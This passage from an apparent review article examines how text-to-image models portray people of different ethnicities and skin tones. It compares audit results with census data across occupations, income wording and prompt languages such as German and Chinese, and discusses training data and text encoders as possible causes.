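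### Compared with the people who do the jobs

A 60 percent white share might be too high or too low for a given occupation. Mucher and colleagues compared images from three models with US Census data for each occupation. They asked for "a person who works as a" lawyer, nurse and so on, with 100 images for each of 50 jobs. Only this part of their audit used unspecified prompts, since the other prompts name a place or a surname.

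Google's Imagen 4 Fast came closest to the census on average for these jobs, with a TVD of 0.313. Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs, was close behind at 0.330. To match the census, on average about a third of the people shown in each job would have to look different. Chance explains only a small part of this gap. Both models drew too many white people, and Imagen's excess for occupations was 20 percent.

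The choice of jobs probably makes these distances larger than a random list would. Mucher and colleagues chose occupations in which each ethnic group is especially well represented, so jobs with many Black, Asian or Latino workers are more common in the reference than in the US economy. A model that draws nearly everyone as white will do badly on such a list. The list is a reasonable test of whether a model responds to real differences between jobs, but the 20 percent does not measure an excess over the whole US workforce.

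Imagen's result for Black people is the starkest in the audit. The Gemini classifier labeled only 172 people as Black, or about 1.1 percent, across all 15,000 Imagen images, including those for places and surnames. The audit included many of those places and surnames because many Black people live there or have that name. Imagen drew too few Black people whenever they made up more than 5 percent of the real group.

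Doctors are the most frequently audited profession, and most of these audits find too many white people and too few Asian people. *Generative AI in Medicine* reports on 1,900 generated photos of doctors, 100 for each of 19 specialties. In internal medicine, the generated doctors were 75.6 percent white, 10.2 percent Asian and 8.2 percent Black, while real doctors in the specialty were 44.2 percent white, 23.5 percent Asian and 6.4 percent Black. Another 25.9 percent of the real doctors were listed as "other or unknown". If many of them are white, the white excess is smaller than these figures suggest. Any Asian doctors among them would only make the Asian shortfall larger.

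The shortfall varies by specialty. In family medicine, 11.8 percent of the generated doctors and 13.2 percent of the real ones were Asian, a difference well within the sampling error of about 6 points. Black doctors were overrepresented, at 12.9 percent of the generated doctors and 5.7 percent of the real ones. The physicians in the audit by Lee and colleagues also included too many Black people and too few Asian people.

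Ordinary photographs on the web may account for some of the overrepresentation of white people in generated images. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that 81 percent of generated eye doctors were white, compared with 74 percent in search-engine images and 69 percent in the US profession. White eye doctors were therefore overrepresented by 5 percentage points in search results and 12 in generated images. A model that reproduced the web's proportions would still show too many white eye doctors, though this doesn't show that the models learned from those particular pictures.

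White people were also overrepresented in a study of AI-generated pictures of patients, compared with the people who have the diseases shown. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* describes 9,060 images covering 29 diseases, which were made with Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney and labelled by twelve raters.

Mucher and colleagues measured how varied the people in each group looked, which a count of faces doesn't show. They converted each face to an embedding, then subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within each group. A larger result means that members of the group look more alike. Images of Black people were the least varied in all three models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the result for faces was 0.107 for white people and 0.065 for Asian people, so the white faces were more alike.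 These figures include the surname prompts, so they are only a rough guide to what an unspecified prompt would produce.

### Words about status and income

A prompt can affect who appears in an image even if it names no ethnicity. In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) used plain prompts such as "A photo of an anesthesiologist" to ask DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Gemini for images of people in anesthesiology, pain medicine and intensive care, from trainees to heads of department. In July and August 2025, the team generated 100 individual portraits for each of ten roles on each system, plus 400 group pictures.

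Two anesthesiologists labelled 68 percent of the people white on average. For leadership roles, the white share exceeded 80 percent in several systems, so adding "head of" changed the mix in the same direction as a workplace hierarchy would. The audit has no figures for real department heads, who may be whiter than their staff. The reviewers recorded only whether a person looked white, so the audit doesn't show whether the missing people were Asian, Black or from another group. In the group pictures, Gemini and Leonardo drew slightly more nonwhite people, but white people remained the majority.

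In *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (2026), Maurya, Shukla and Panat isolated the effect of income better. They asked three commercial models for portraits of people in 210 occupations, once "from a high income family" and once "from a low income family". They then repeated both requests with stricter instructions for a neutral expression, a plain background and no makeup. Removing failed images left 2,515 portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated each person's skin on the Monk scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The table counts ratings from 1 to 5 as light.

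| Model | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100.0% | 83.7% | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 4.26 | 5.06 |

Across the three models, the share of people with darker skin rose from 3.6 percent for high-income families to 30.6 percent for low-income families. Every occupation appeared with both incomes, so the jobs can't explain the increase. Some job titles, such as "boda boda driver" (an East African motorcycle taxi driver), suggest a place, but they appear equally in both sets.

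The stricter instructions raised the share of light-skinned people from 63.0 to 75.9 percent for low-income prompts but made little difference for high-income ones. The gap in average skin tone between high- and low-income prompts shrank in all three models, but by amounts too small to rule out chance. A more formal style of portrait may therefore weaken the effect of the income phrase somewhat, but it clearly doesn't remove it.

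Every prompt Maurya and colleagues used included an income phrase, so it is unclear whether "high income" produces lighter skin than the default, "low income" produces darker skin, or both. GPT-5 mini, which rated the skin tones, agreed with the standard labels better than the average human volunteer did, but that test used real photographs, not generated images. The absolute tones depend on the rating method. Balestrio's software rated the people Gemini generated for the plain prompt "person" at an average between 4.2 and 5.1 on the same scale, which is in the range GPT-5 mini assigned to people from low-income families. The difference between two prompts rated by the same method is more reliable than either average.

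This audit measured only skin tone, so it can't show whether the low-income phrase also changes the Asian share. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* gives a reason to suspect it might. That audit labelled ethnicity and compared three versions of Stable Diffusion. The table shows the largest group for each prompt and that group's share.

| Prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
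| Poor person | Black, 46.8% | Black, 57.1% | Asian, 70.5% |
| Illegal person | Latino, 89.6% | Black, 62.8% | Asian, 67.3% |
| Housekeeper | Asian, 66.0% | White, 87.0% | Asian, 73.5% |
| Taxi driver | White, 30.2% | Latino, 31.0% | Asian, 68.1% |
| CEO | White, 55.1% | White, 90.7% | White, 59.6% |
| Pilot | White, 84.4% | White, 78.6% | White, 87.8% |

Almost none of the poor people were white in any version. They were mostly Black in the two older versions and mostly Asian in XL. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* suggests that the developers added training pictures of Asian people with stereotyped features, but this is a guess, because XL's training data are not public.

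Words about character and appearance had similar effects. For "a thug", 86 percent of the people XL generated were Black, and for "a terrorist", two thirds were Middle Eastern. For "an attractive person", 68.8 percent were white, and for "a seductive person", 77.1 percent were Asian. Emotion words can instead raise the share of white people, as Wei and colleagues found for sadness and fear.

In these results, higher status does not consistently go with lighter skin. Among Flux Schnell's Black workers, Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between lighter skin and the typical pay of the occupation. Compared with the census, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo overrepresented Asian people among CEOs and underrepresented them among nail technicians, nearly the reverse of XL's pattern for taxi drivers and housekeepers. Stating family income in the prompt may have a stronger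 effect than the pay a job title implies, but no audit here compared the two directly.

### When most of the people are not white

Taxi drivers and housekeepers show the clearest Asian majorities under English prompts. Each result comes from about 50 images, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, more than half of XL's taxi drivers would look Asian, so the small sample doesn't explain the majority. Labelling errors probably don't explain it either, because people settled the cases where the two classifiers disagreed.

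These results are unusual because of the choice of prompts. White people were the largest group in XL's pictures for the other eight occupations, and they were 60.7 percent of the people it drew for Gupta and Brown, whose list has neither taxi drivers nor housekeepers. So XL draws mostly Asian people for certain jobs and descriptions, not by default.

A pooled share also reveals little about which occupations a group appears in. If XL had drawn no Asian people in the other eight occupations, the average over all ten would still be 14.2 percent, slightly more than the 13.3 percent that Gupta and Brown found over their 20 jobs. An ordinary-looking Asian share could therefore come from Asian people appearing in every occupation or only in a few poorly paid ones.

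Who appears can also depend on the model. Mucher and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Imagen and Flux the same prompts, generated the same number of images with each and used the same classifier. Only Stable Diffusion generated too few white people compared with the census. It also generated too few Black and Latino people, so the surplus was mainly Asian people. Its average total variation distance (TVD) for occupations was 0.420, well above the averages for the other two models.

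The classifier's tendency to label white-looking people Latino can't explain the result, because Latino people were also scarce in this model's pictures. Two other Stable Diffusion models, XL and 3 Medium, produced clear white majorities for Gupta and Brown. Even closely related versions may therefore have different defaults, so "Stable Diffusion" is too broad a label for a claim about who appears.

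The developer's country doesn't determine which ethnicities appear either. Wei and colleagues tested eight models with one prompt and one classifier. Hunyuan-DiT, a Chinese model, generated far more Asian people than most of the others, but more than 80 percent of the people generated by Kolors, another Chinese model, were white.

DALL-E 3 is the most puzzling exception. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compared three systems' pictures of critical care physicians with US workforce data.

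| Source | Nonwhite, adult critical care | Nonwhite, pediatric critical care |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 43.3% | 53.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 40.7% | 46.0% |
| Real attending physicians | 45.6% | 36.5% |

These figures group together everyone who isn't white, so they don't show what share looked Asian. But another audit, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, found that most of the people in DALL-E 3's images looked Asian before any attempt at correction.

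Beldagli and colleagues found almost the opposite. They also asked for images of hospital specialists, including intensive care doctors, and the people DALL-E 3 drew were among the most uniformly white of the four systems they tested. With 100 portraits for each role, chance can't account for a difference this large. Unusual labelling in the critical care audit probably doesn't explain it either, because its raters found that the share of nonwhite doctors in Midjourney's and Stable Diffusion's adult care images roughly matched the real workforce. This suggests the raters weren't reluctant to call people white. The audit by Klassert and colleagues falls between the two, with about 41 percent of the workers DALL-E 3 drew from English prompts labelled Asian or Indian.

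Prompt revision is one plausible explanation for why these audits disagree, because two teams who type nearly the same words may send different text to the image model. OpenAI can also change the rewriting instructions without changing the product's name. If it did so between these audits, each may be right about the version of DALL-E 3 it tested.

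## What changes when the same request is written in another language

Most of the counts so far come from English prompts. When the prompt is in German, most of the tested models generate more white people and fewer Asian and Black people. Chinese prompts seem to change the mix much less, at least in models from Chinese developers. Studies that count both perceived-Asian people and non-Asian people of color have apparently compared English only with German and Chinese.

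### The same jobs in English and German

Klassert and colleagues chose five models that people in Germany could use and that returned an image for a German prompt. A model can return an image without having learned much German. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) lists two of the five, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, among the models whose developers don't explicitly advertise support for languages other than English. For these two, the German results show what users get in a language the developers may not have planned for.

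Each occupation has three kinds of English prompt: the job title ("an accountant"), a description ("a person who manages finances for others as a profession") and a group ("a group of accountants"). The German set has the same three kinds plus two forms with no English equivalent, the feminine "Buchhalterin" and the gender-star "Buchhalter\*in", which joins the masculine and feminine forms into one word. The full collection has 21,140 images.

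In the table, each cell gives the English share first and the German share second. Non-Asian people of color are again the faces labelled Black or Indian. The last column is the TVD between the two languages, calculated from all four categories.

| Model | White | Asian | Non-Asian people of color | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% → 96.7% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 16.3% → 1.0% | 0.29 |
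| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% → 81.5% | 11.9% → 2.4% | 18.4% → 16.2% | 0.13 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% → 93.8% | 5.8% → 3.4% | 7.5% → 2.8% | 0.07 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% → 88.2% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 7.5% → 9.5% | 0.06 |
| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% → 46.3% | 17.3% → 14.9% | 39.7% → 38.8% | 0.05 |

In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the model from the accountant example, the Asian share falls to about a seventh of its level with English prompts, and the share of non-Asian people of color falls to about a seventeenth of its level.

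In Midjourney, the nonwhite share of people falls from 30.3 to 18.6 percent, mostly because fewer Asian people appear. Their share drops by four fifths, while the share of non-Asian people of color drops by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance alone with this many images. Counting the two groups together would hide this difference.

FLUX.1-dev has lower shares of both groups in English, and both shares fall in German. DALL-E 3's shares hardly change. The 2.4-point drop in its Asian share is only slightly larger than sampling error would explain if every image were independent, and images made from the same prompt probably aren't. Klassert and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 first translates German prompts into English, which may be why the language matters so little. The share of white people in Playground v2.5's images falls slightly in German. Its Asian share doubles but is still the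 lowest of any model in German, because it was so low in English.

### Which groups shrink in German

In a simple average over the five models, the perceived-Asian share falls by about half, from 10.4 to 5.1 percent, and the share of non-Asian people of color falls by about a quarter, from 17.9 to 13.6 percent. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium accounts for much of these declines. Without it, the perceived-Asian share still falls by about a third, but the share of non-Asian people of color falls by only 8 percent.

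The second group holds up better because it combines two labels that behave differently:

| Model | Black, English | Black, German | Indian, English | Indian, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 8.3% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 7.7% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Playground v2.5 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| DALL-E 3 | 16.2% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

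The share of Black people is lower with German prompts in all five models, even in Playground v2.5, where the overall share of people of color rises. On average it falls from 8.1 to 4.4 percent, a drop nearly as steep as that for Asian people. The share of Indian people rises in three models and falls in two, so its average barely changes.

The "Indian" label can also include Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces, so German prompts may still reduce the share of people who look Indian. Playground's extra "Indian" faces might be people whom a viewer in Germany would call Turkish or Arab, but the published shares don't show whether they are. The Asian and Black labels are more reliable, and so are the declines in those shares.

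How easily a user would notice the difference depends on the model. If each request returns four faces, drawn independently, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produces four white faces about 21 percent of the time in English and 87 percent of the time in German. In Midjourney, the figures are 24 and 44 percent, a difference that someone using both languages would notice only by keeping a tally.

The language also matters more than the broad type of job. Klassert and colleagues grouped the occupations into six categories and pooled the results from all five models. The white share ranged from 72.7 percent in service and hospitality to 78.6 percent in construction and maintenance, a spread of about 6 points. Switching from English to German changes the white share by 12 points in Midjourney and 29 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown found in English that single occupations can differ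 from each other much more than these categories do, so the results don't show that language matters more than occupation in general.

### Whether the extra German wordings explain the shift

The German prompts include feminine job titles, so they are not an exact translation of the English set. If a model draws women with a different ethnic mix from men, adding these titles would change the ethnic shares even if the German language had no effect. The number of added prompts is also unclear. Klassert and colleagues list five kinds of German prompt, but their total of 604 is enough for only four kinds with 151 occupations each, so either one or two kinds probably lack an English counterpart.

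A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of the German faces came from wordings with no English counterpart, and that those wordings produced no Asian people at all. All the Asian faces would then come from the matched prompts, and the Asian share there would be

$$a_{\text{matched}} = \frac{a_{\text{German}}}{1-u}$$

If each kind contributes equally many faces, $u$ is 0.25 with one unmatched kind out of four and 0.4 with two out of five. For both Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Midjourney, the matched Asian share could then be at most 3.2 percent in the first case and 4.0 percent in the second. The Asian share in English is 16.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 11.9 percent for Midjourney, so the extra wordings can't explain either large drop.

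The smaller changes are less certain. FLUX.1-dev's matched Asian share could be as high as 5.6 percent in the second case, almost the same as the English 5.8 percent. In DALL-E 3 and Playground v2.5, the extra wordings could explain the whole change in the Asian share. Comparing only the three kinds of prompt that exist in both languages would settle this without new images.

The group pictures add a further uncertainty because the published shares are shares of faces, and each group picture contains several. If every face counts separately, group pictures count for more than portraits. Faces within one picture may also resemble each other more than faces from different pictures, which would make the effective sample smaller than the number of faces.

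In all five models, prompts that described the occupation or asked for a group gave ethnic shares closer to an equal split than prompts that named the occupation. Klassert and colleagues also found that German prompts consistently gave shares further from an equal split than English ones. This seems to conflict with Playground v2.5's overall shares, which are slightly closer to equal in German. The two findings can both be true if the researchers scored each prompt separately before averaging, which can give a different result from pooling the images first.

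### Whether people notice

Klassert and colleagues also built a website where visitors saw pictures from two models for the same prompt and voted on which model was less biased. "Bias" here covered both gender and ethnicity, compared with what people expect to see in society. Over one month, visitors made 251 comparisons with English prompts and 208 with German ones. The researchers converted the votes into ratings like those used in chess, in which a lead of $d$ points means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model with probability

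$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In English, DALL-E 3 was rated 1,050 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 1,033, which implies that voters would prefer DALL-E 3 about 52 percent of the time. In German, the ratings were 1,157 and 961, which implies about 76 percent. The larger gap in German is consistent with voters noticing how uniform Stable Diffusion's German pictures were.

The evidence is thin, though. The German comparisons covered four models, so each pair was compared only about 35 times. The votes also mix two kinds of bias, and the researchers deliberately collected no information about the voters. The votes track the counts only loosely. In the English ratings, Midjourney came first with 1,061 points, even though 70 percent of the people in its images were white, compared with 43 percent for DALL-E 3. Some visitors may have compared the pictures with the people they expect to meet in that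 job rather than with an equal split.

### Chinese models in English and Chinese

If a German prompt produces more people who look stereotypically German, a Chinese prompt might produce more people who look Chinese. Wei and colleagues tested this with four models from Chinese developers: Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1.

The study started with an English audit of these four models and four Western ones. Pooled over all eight models, 49.0 percent of the faces were white, 26.3 percent were Asian and 24.7 percent were non-Asian people of color. But no single model produced this mix. Proteus, SANA and Kolors were the three models with white shares above 80 percent, while about 90 percent of Hunyuan's faces were Asian. Hunyuan produced roughly 900 of the 2,102 Asian faces, and the Asian share across the other seven models was about 17 percent.

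The share of other people of color varies just as much between models. Black people made up about 20 percent of the faces from Qwen and Wan2.1, slightly more than the researchers' figure of 16.9 percent for the world, but only 0.3 percent of those from Kolors and 0.1 percent of those from Hunyuan. None of the faces from SANA, a Western model, were Black.

For the retest, Wei and colleagues translated the English prompt directly into Chinese and kept all other settings the same. They describe the changes as generally modest. White people remained overrepresented, and the mix was far from that of China's population, which is about 91 percent Han Chinese.

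According to the paper's main text, Chinese prompts raised the share of white faces in Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1, and according to the supplement, they slightly raised the share of Asian faces in the same three models. Neither passage gives percentages.

The two statements don't contradict each other, because the shares of all groups have to add up to 100 percent. If the white and Asian shares both rose, the share of non-Asian people of color must have fallen by the same total amount:

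$$\Delta_{\text{white}} + \Delta_{\text{Asian}} = -\,\Delta_{\text{non-Asian people of color}}$$

The white and Asian shares could both rise in Qwen and Wan2.1 when the prompt is in Chinese, since a fifth of the faces from English prompts were Black and others fell into the "Others" category. In Hunyuan, about 90 percent of the faces from English prompts were already Asian, so any rise in both shares must be small and come almost entirely from "Others". If both statements are correct, the clearest effect of writing in Chinese was a drop in the share of people who look neither white nor Asian, though neither passage mentions it.

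Without the percentages, readers can't easily tell whether these changes are real. With 1,000 images per language, a difference between two shares near 50 percent is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 4 points. For shares near 90 percent, the threshold is about 2.6 points. A "slight" rise in the Asian share could fall below either threshold. The supplement also describes all four Chinese models as overrepresenting white people when prompted in English. For Hunyuan, this can be true only relative to the population of China. If 90 percent of the people it draws are Asian, at most 10 percent are white, which is less than the white share of the world population, about 11 percent.

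Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt language alone is unlikely to explain the ethnic shares, and that seems right for these four models. Prompt language clearly affects the gender of the people Kolors draws. Women made up 46.2 percent of them in English and 0.3 percent in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt contains no gender marker. Yet Kolors still drew too many white people in Chinese.

The Chinese and German results are hard to compare because the two audits had no models in common, and one used prompts for workers while the other used prompts for a person. The developers of the models in the Chinese audit presumably trained them on a lot of Chinese text. The large shift with German prompts was in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which isn't advertised as supporting German. A language may therefore change the faces most when the model handles it poorly, but two languages are too few to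 establish that.

Testing Western models in Chinese would help. Wei and colleagues left them out, saying they don't accept Chinese input. But Holtermann and colleagues generated images from Chinese prompts with FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the prompt language strongly affected FLUX.1-dev's output.

### Fourteen languages, but a named culture in every prompt

Holtermann and colleagues measured what image models produce when the language of a prompt and its content point to different cultures, as in a Korean request for a picture of a German person. They combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three simple sentences. Native speakers translated the sentences from English into 13 languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Amharic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Each of seven models generated one image per prompt, for a total of about 150,000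 images.

The researchers converted each image $o$ into an embedding $e_o$. They then compared it with two averages: the average $\mathrm{sem}_c$ of all images for the named culture $c$, and the average $\mathrm{sur}_l$ of all images from prompts in language $l$. The score is the difference between the two similarities:

$$\mathrm{SoS} = \cos(\mathrm{sem}_c, e_o) - \cos(\mathrm{sur}_l, e_o)$$

A negative score means the picture looks more like a typical picture for that language than a typical picture of the named culture. Six of the seven models had a negative average, and the lowest was −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. FLUX.1-dev had strongly negative scores for Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Finnish. Only AltDiffusion, a model built for several languages, had a positive average (0.05). Even AltDiffusion followed the language more closely than the named culture in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish,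 which its developers hadn't included in its training.

Holtermann and colleagues call a language effect strong when its typical score is in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language. Some combinations will therefore count as strong however small the effects are, so the label is useful mainly for identifying which combinations have the strongest effects. The score matched the majority judgment of three human annotators only 74 percent of the time, or 79 percent excluding English prompts.

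The audit gives some indirect evidence about who appears in the images. The researchers had another model describe the pictures and looked for words that were unusually common in one language. For AltDiffusion's Hindi prompts, "Indian" appeared in more than 19 percent of the descriptions and "saree" in more than 16 percent, even though the prompts covered all 171 cultures equally. The audit doesn't count ethnic groups, so the shares of Asian people and other people of color can't be calculated from it. Every prompt also names a culture, so the audit doesn't show who appears when the culture is left unspecified.

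If Hindi has this effect when the prompt names another culture, it would probably have at least as large an effect when the prompt names none. The Hindi result would then resemble the German one, with more people who fit the stereotype of the language's speakers. But a word in a description may refer to clothing or setting rather than to a face. For example, more than 20 percent of the descriptions of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts contained words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush", which describe a landscape and don't show whether the person looked Ethiopian.

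### Nine languages, but only gender

Klassert and colleagues took their job prompts from MAGBIG (Multilingual Assessment of Gender Bias in Image Generation), a benchmark that Friedrich and colleagues built and used to test five models. Its 3,630 prompts cover 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish.

Klassert and colleagues describe MAGBIG as a benchmark for both gender and ethnicity, but it reports only perceived gender. Friedrich and colleagues say they focused on gender because it has a connection with grammar that other kinds of bias lack. Their finding that the share of each gender varies between languages therefore doesn't show that the share of each ethnic group does too.

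The images from the gender study could probably still be used to measure how the share of Asian people and other people of color changes with the language of the prompt. For each prompt, the researchers generated pictures until they had 100 with a visible face, and they labelled the faces with FairFace. FairFace's race labels, which the study didn't use, might be enough to make this comparison across nine languages without generating new pictures.

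Any such count can be misleading when the model hasn't learned the language of the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues found that gender shares were often closer to an even split in these cases, but the pictures also matched the prompts badly. They call the results almost random, so the more even split didn't mean the model was fairer. For some languages, a model needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. The researchers gave up on a language when five occupations each took more than 1,000 attempts, which is why there are no Korean or Chinese results for MultiFusion.

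An ethnic count could mislead in the same way. A model that can't process a Korean prompt might produce a varied mix of people only because the prompt has little effect on the image. An audit should therefore report how often the pictures show the requested job, and how many attempts each language took, along with the ethnic shares. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's German results don't look like this kind of failure, because random output would be unlikely to show white people 97 percent of the time.

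### Dialects within English

*DrawL* (2024) found that even small grammatical changes within English shifted the skin tone of the people in generated images. It compared prompts in mainstream American English with versions that had the same content but used grammatical constructions from dialects associated with marginalized groups. None of the prompts named an ethnicity.

The models in that study are now old, so its main value is historical. It showed early on that the form of a sentence can act as a cue to ethnicity. It also complicates the idea of an English default, because the large English audits use short, standard sentences and their results may not hold for users who write English differently. The study measured skin tone, so it doesn't show how the Asian share changes.

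### How few languages have both counts

None of the larger multilingual audits has everything needed to compare the ethnicity of the people shown across languages. Urman and colleagues covered the most languages, 15, but examined the rewritten prompts rather than the people in the images.

| Audit | Prompt languages | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Klassert and colleagues | English, German | White, Black, Asian and Indian shares |
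| Wei and colleagues | English, Chinese | White, Black, Asian and "Others" shares |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 9 languages | Perceived gender |
| Holtermann and colleagues | 14 languages | Similarity to the named culture or to the prompt language |
| Urman and colleagues | 15 languages | Cultural content of rewritten prompts |

Researchers appear to have compared only two language pairs, English with German in five models and English with Chinese in four others. Only the German audit reports numerical shares for both languages. There seem to be no comparable counts for Hindi, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Swahili or Amharic, some of which have hundreds of millions of speakers.

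The number of images needed isn't the main obstacle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the Asian share from 16 to 10 percent, an audit needs about 490 independent images per language, or about 6,900 per model for fourteen languages. Friedrich and colleagues estimate that running their full benchmark, with 100 images for each of 3,630 prompts, on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would cost more than $30,000. At the same price per image, 6,900 images would cost a few hundred dollars.

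Native speakers who checked the machine-translated prompts for Friedrich and colleagues corrected about 10 percent of them. The software had translated "groundskeeper" into German as "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor"; the right word was "Platzwart". An error like that changes the job as well as the language, so either could explain a change in the people shown.

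## Why the language of a prompt can change the faces

Changing the language of a prompt could change the faces through the training data, if captions in different languages accompany pictures of different people, or through the text encoder, if it turns a sentence and its translation into different numbers. The evidence for the encoder is more direct. The most important evidence on the training data, a count of faces by caption language, is still missing.

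### Captions and the people they accompany

Developers train image models on very large sets of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Someone who photographs the staff of a bakery in Leipzig will probably write the caption in German, and most of the staff will probably look white. If this is typical, pictures with German captions show a larger share of white people than pictures with English captions, which come from all over the world. A model trained on these pairs would draw more white people for a German prompt than for an English one, even if its encoder handled German perfectly.

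This explanation is plausible, but researchers have measured only part of it. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, counted faces in a public collection of web pictures that developers have used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. They sampled about a million links, half from the collection's English part and half from its multilingual part, but only 46 percent still led to the original picture. After dropping very small faces, they had 37,331 left from the English part and 42,571 from the multilingual part.

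The classifiers FairFace and DeepFace both labeled 50 to 60 percent of the faces in each part as white, and few as Black, Indian or Latino. DeepFace labeled more faces as Asian, while FairFace labeled more as Middle Eastern. The multilingual part was only slightly more diverse than the English one.

At first sight this is bad news for the caption explanation, since leaving English hardly changes the mix. But the multilingual part pools many languages, and pooling can hide large differences between them. The overall white share is a weighted average:

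$$P(\text{white}) = \sum_{l} w_l \, P(\text{white} \mid l)$$

Here $w_l$ is the fraction of faces whose caption is in language $l$. Suppose 70 percent of the faces have captions in languages where 70 percent of faces look white, and the rest have captions in languages where 20 percent do. Then 55 percent of all the faces look white, which is in the middle of the measured range. Sorting the same faces by caption language would show whether the share differs between languages in a similar way.

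Some languages may also have too few captioned pictures to give a balanced impression of their speakers. *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) described the lack of high-quality captioned pictures in languages other than English as a primary obstacle to research on multilingual systems. One inference is that when a language has few such pictures, a handful of news sites or travel agencies could determine which people a model associates with it.

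### From the training pictures to the output

A crude comparison suggests that a model can match its training data overall and still exaggerate the majority for a single prompt. Gupta and Brown found that 57.1 percent of the workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers trained on LAION-5B, were white. That is within the range for the training faces. But for the prompt "CEO", *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that 90.7 percent of the faces from the same version were white.

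The 90.7 percent doesn't prove exaggeration either, because the fair comparison would be with training pictures of CEOs, and those are hard to identify. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports the same problem with the gender of lawyers. People don't caption photos on the web the way they write prompts. A caption may give a lawyer's name and firm without the word "lawyer", for example, and a search for that word would miss the picture. The study therefore abandoned estimating a baseline from LAION-5B and looked at how the results change with the settings of the denoising process.

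*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in a related collection and traced how bias passes from the pictures to the models. Wei and colleagues summarize the work as showing that a substantial fraction of the bias in diffusion models can be predicted from which traits and words occur together in the training data. This supports training data as a cause in general, but it doesn't establish that the language of the caption matters. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also warn that an imbalance in a dataset doesn't translate straightforwardly into an imbalance in a model.

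Developers also select among the pictures. *AltDiffusion* (2023), a model for 18 languages, went through two stages of training, first on the multilingual part of LAION-5B and then on LAION Aesthetics, a subset that software had picked for visual appeal. Many developers add preference tuning, which adjusts the model toward pictures that people rated highly. Either step could narrow the range of faces. If 55 percent of the people in the data are white, and a filter keeps 60 percent of the pictures of white people but 40 percent of the others, the white share becomes

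$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.6}{0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.4} \approx 0.65$$

and a second filter with the same preference would bring it to 73 percent. The filter rates are invented. The LAION audit has no count from before and after an aesthetic filter, so the arithmetic shows only that a mild preference, applied more than once, would be enough to turn a modest majority into a large one.

### What an English encoder does with a foreign word

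Early text-to-image systems relied on encoders such as CLIP, trained on English captions. The encoder's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are letter sequences that were frequent in those captions. "Accountant" may be a single token, while "Buchhalter" might be split into "buch", "hal" and "ter", none of which relates to accounting in English. A Chinese character can be split into several bytes that have no meaning individually.

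Sometimes a word in another language is also an English word with a different meaning. AIhub's *An AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026) gives the example of a Dutch prompt for a table and a bear. The Dutch word for bear is "beer", which confuses most image generators.

A prompt broken into fragments can still indicate where it comes from. Even a mostly English collection contains German surnames, Korean shop signs and Hindi film titles, and the pictures next to them often show people from those places. The encoder may therefore have learned little about what the fragments mean but a fair amount about which pictures they appear with. Holtermann and colleagues cite a demonstration by Struppek and colleagues (2024), who replaced a single letter of an English prompt with a lookalike from another script. The prompt looked the same to a human reader, but the swap could add visual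 elements from the culture that uses the script. Translation can't explain this effect, because the prompt was not translated.

*IMAGINE-E* (2025) found that FLUX.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 did poorly with Japanese prompts, and that FLUX.1 also did poorly with Chinese ones. It suggests that their encoders may support only English.

### What a multilingual encoder does, and what it leaves behind

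A multilingual encoder is supposed to give a sentence and its translation the same numbers. One common way to get there is to start from a working English encoder, $f_{\text{en}}$, and train a second encoder, $f_{\text{multi}}$, on pairs of translated sentences. Training reduces the distance between the two results:

$$\left\lVert f_{\text{multi}}(\text{translation}) - f_{\text{en}}(\text{English}) \right\rVert^2$$

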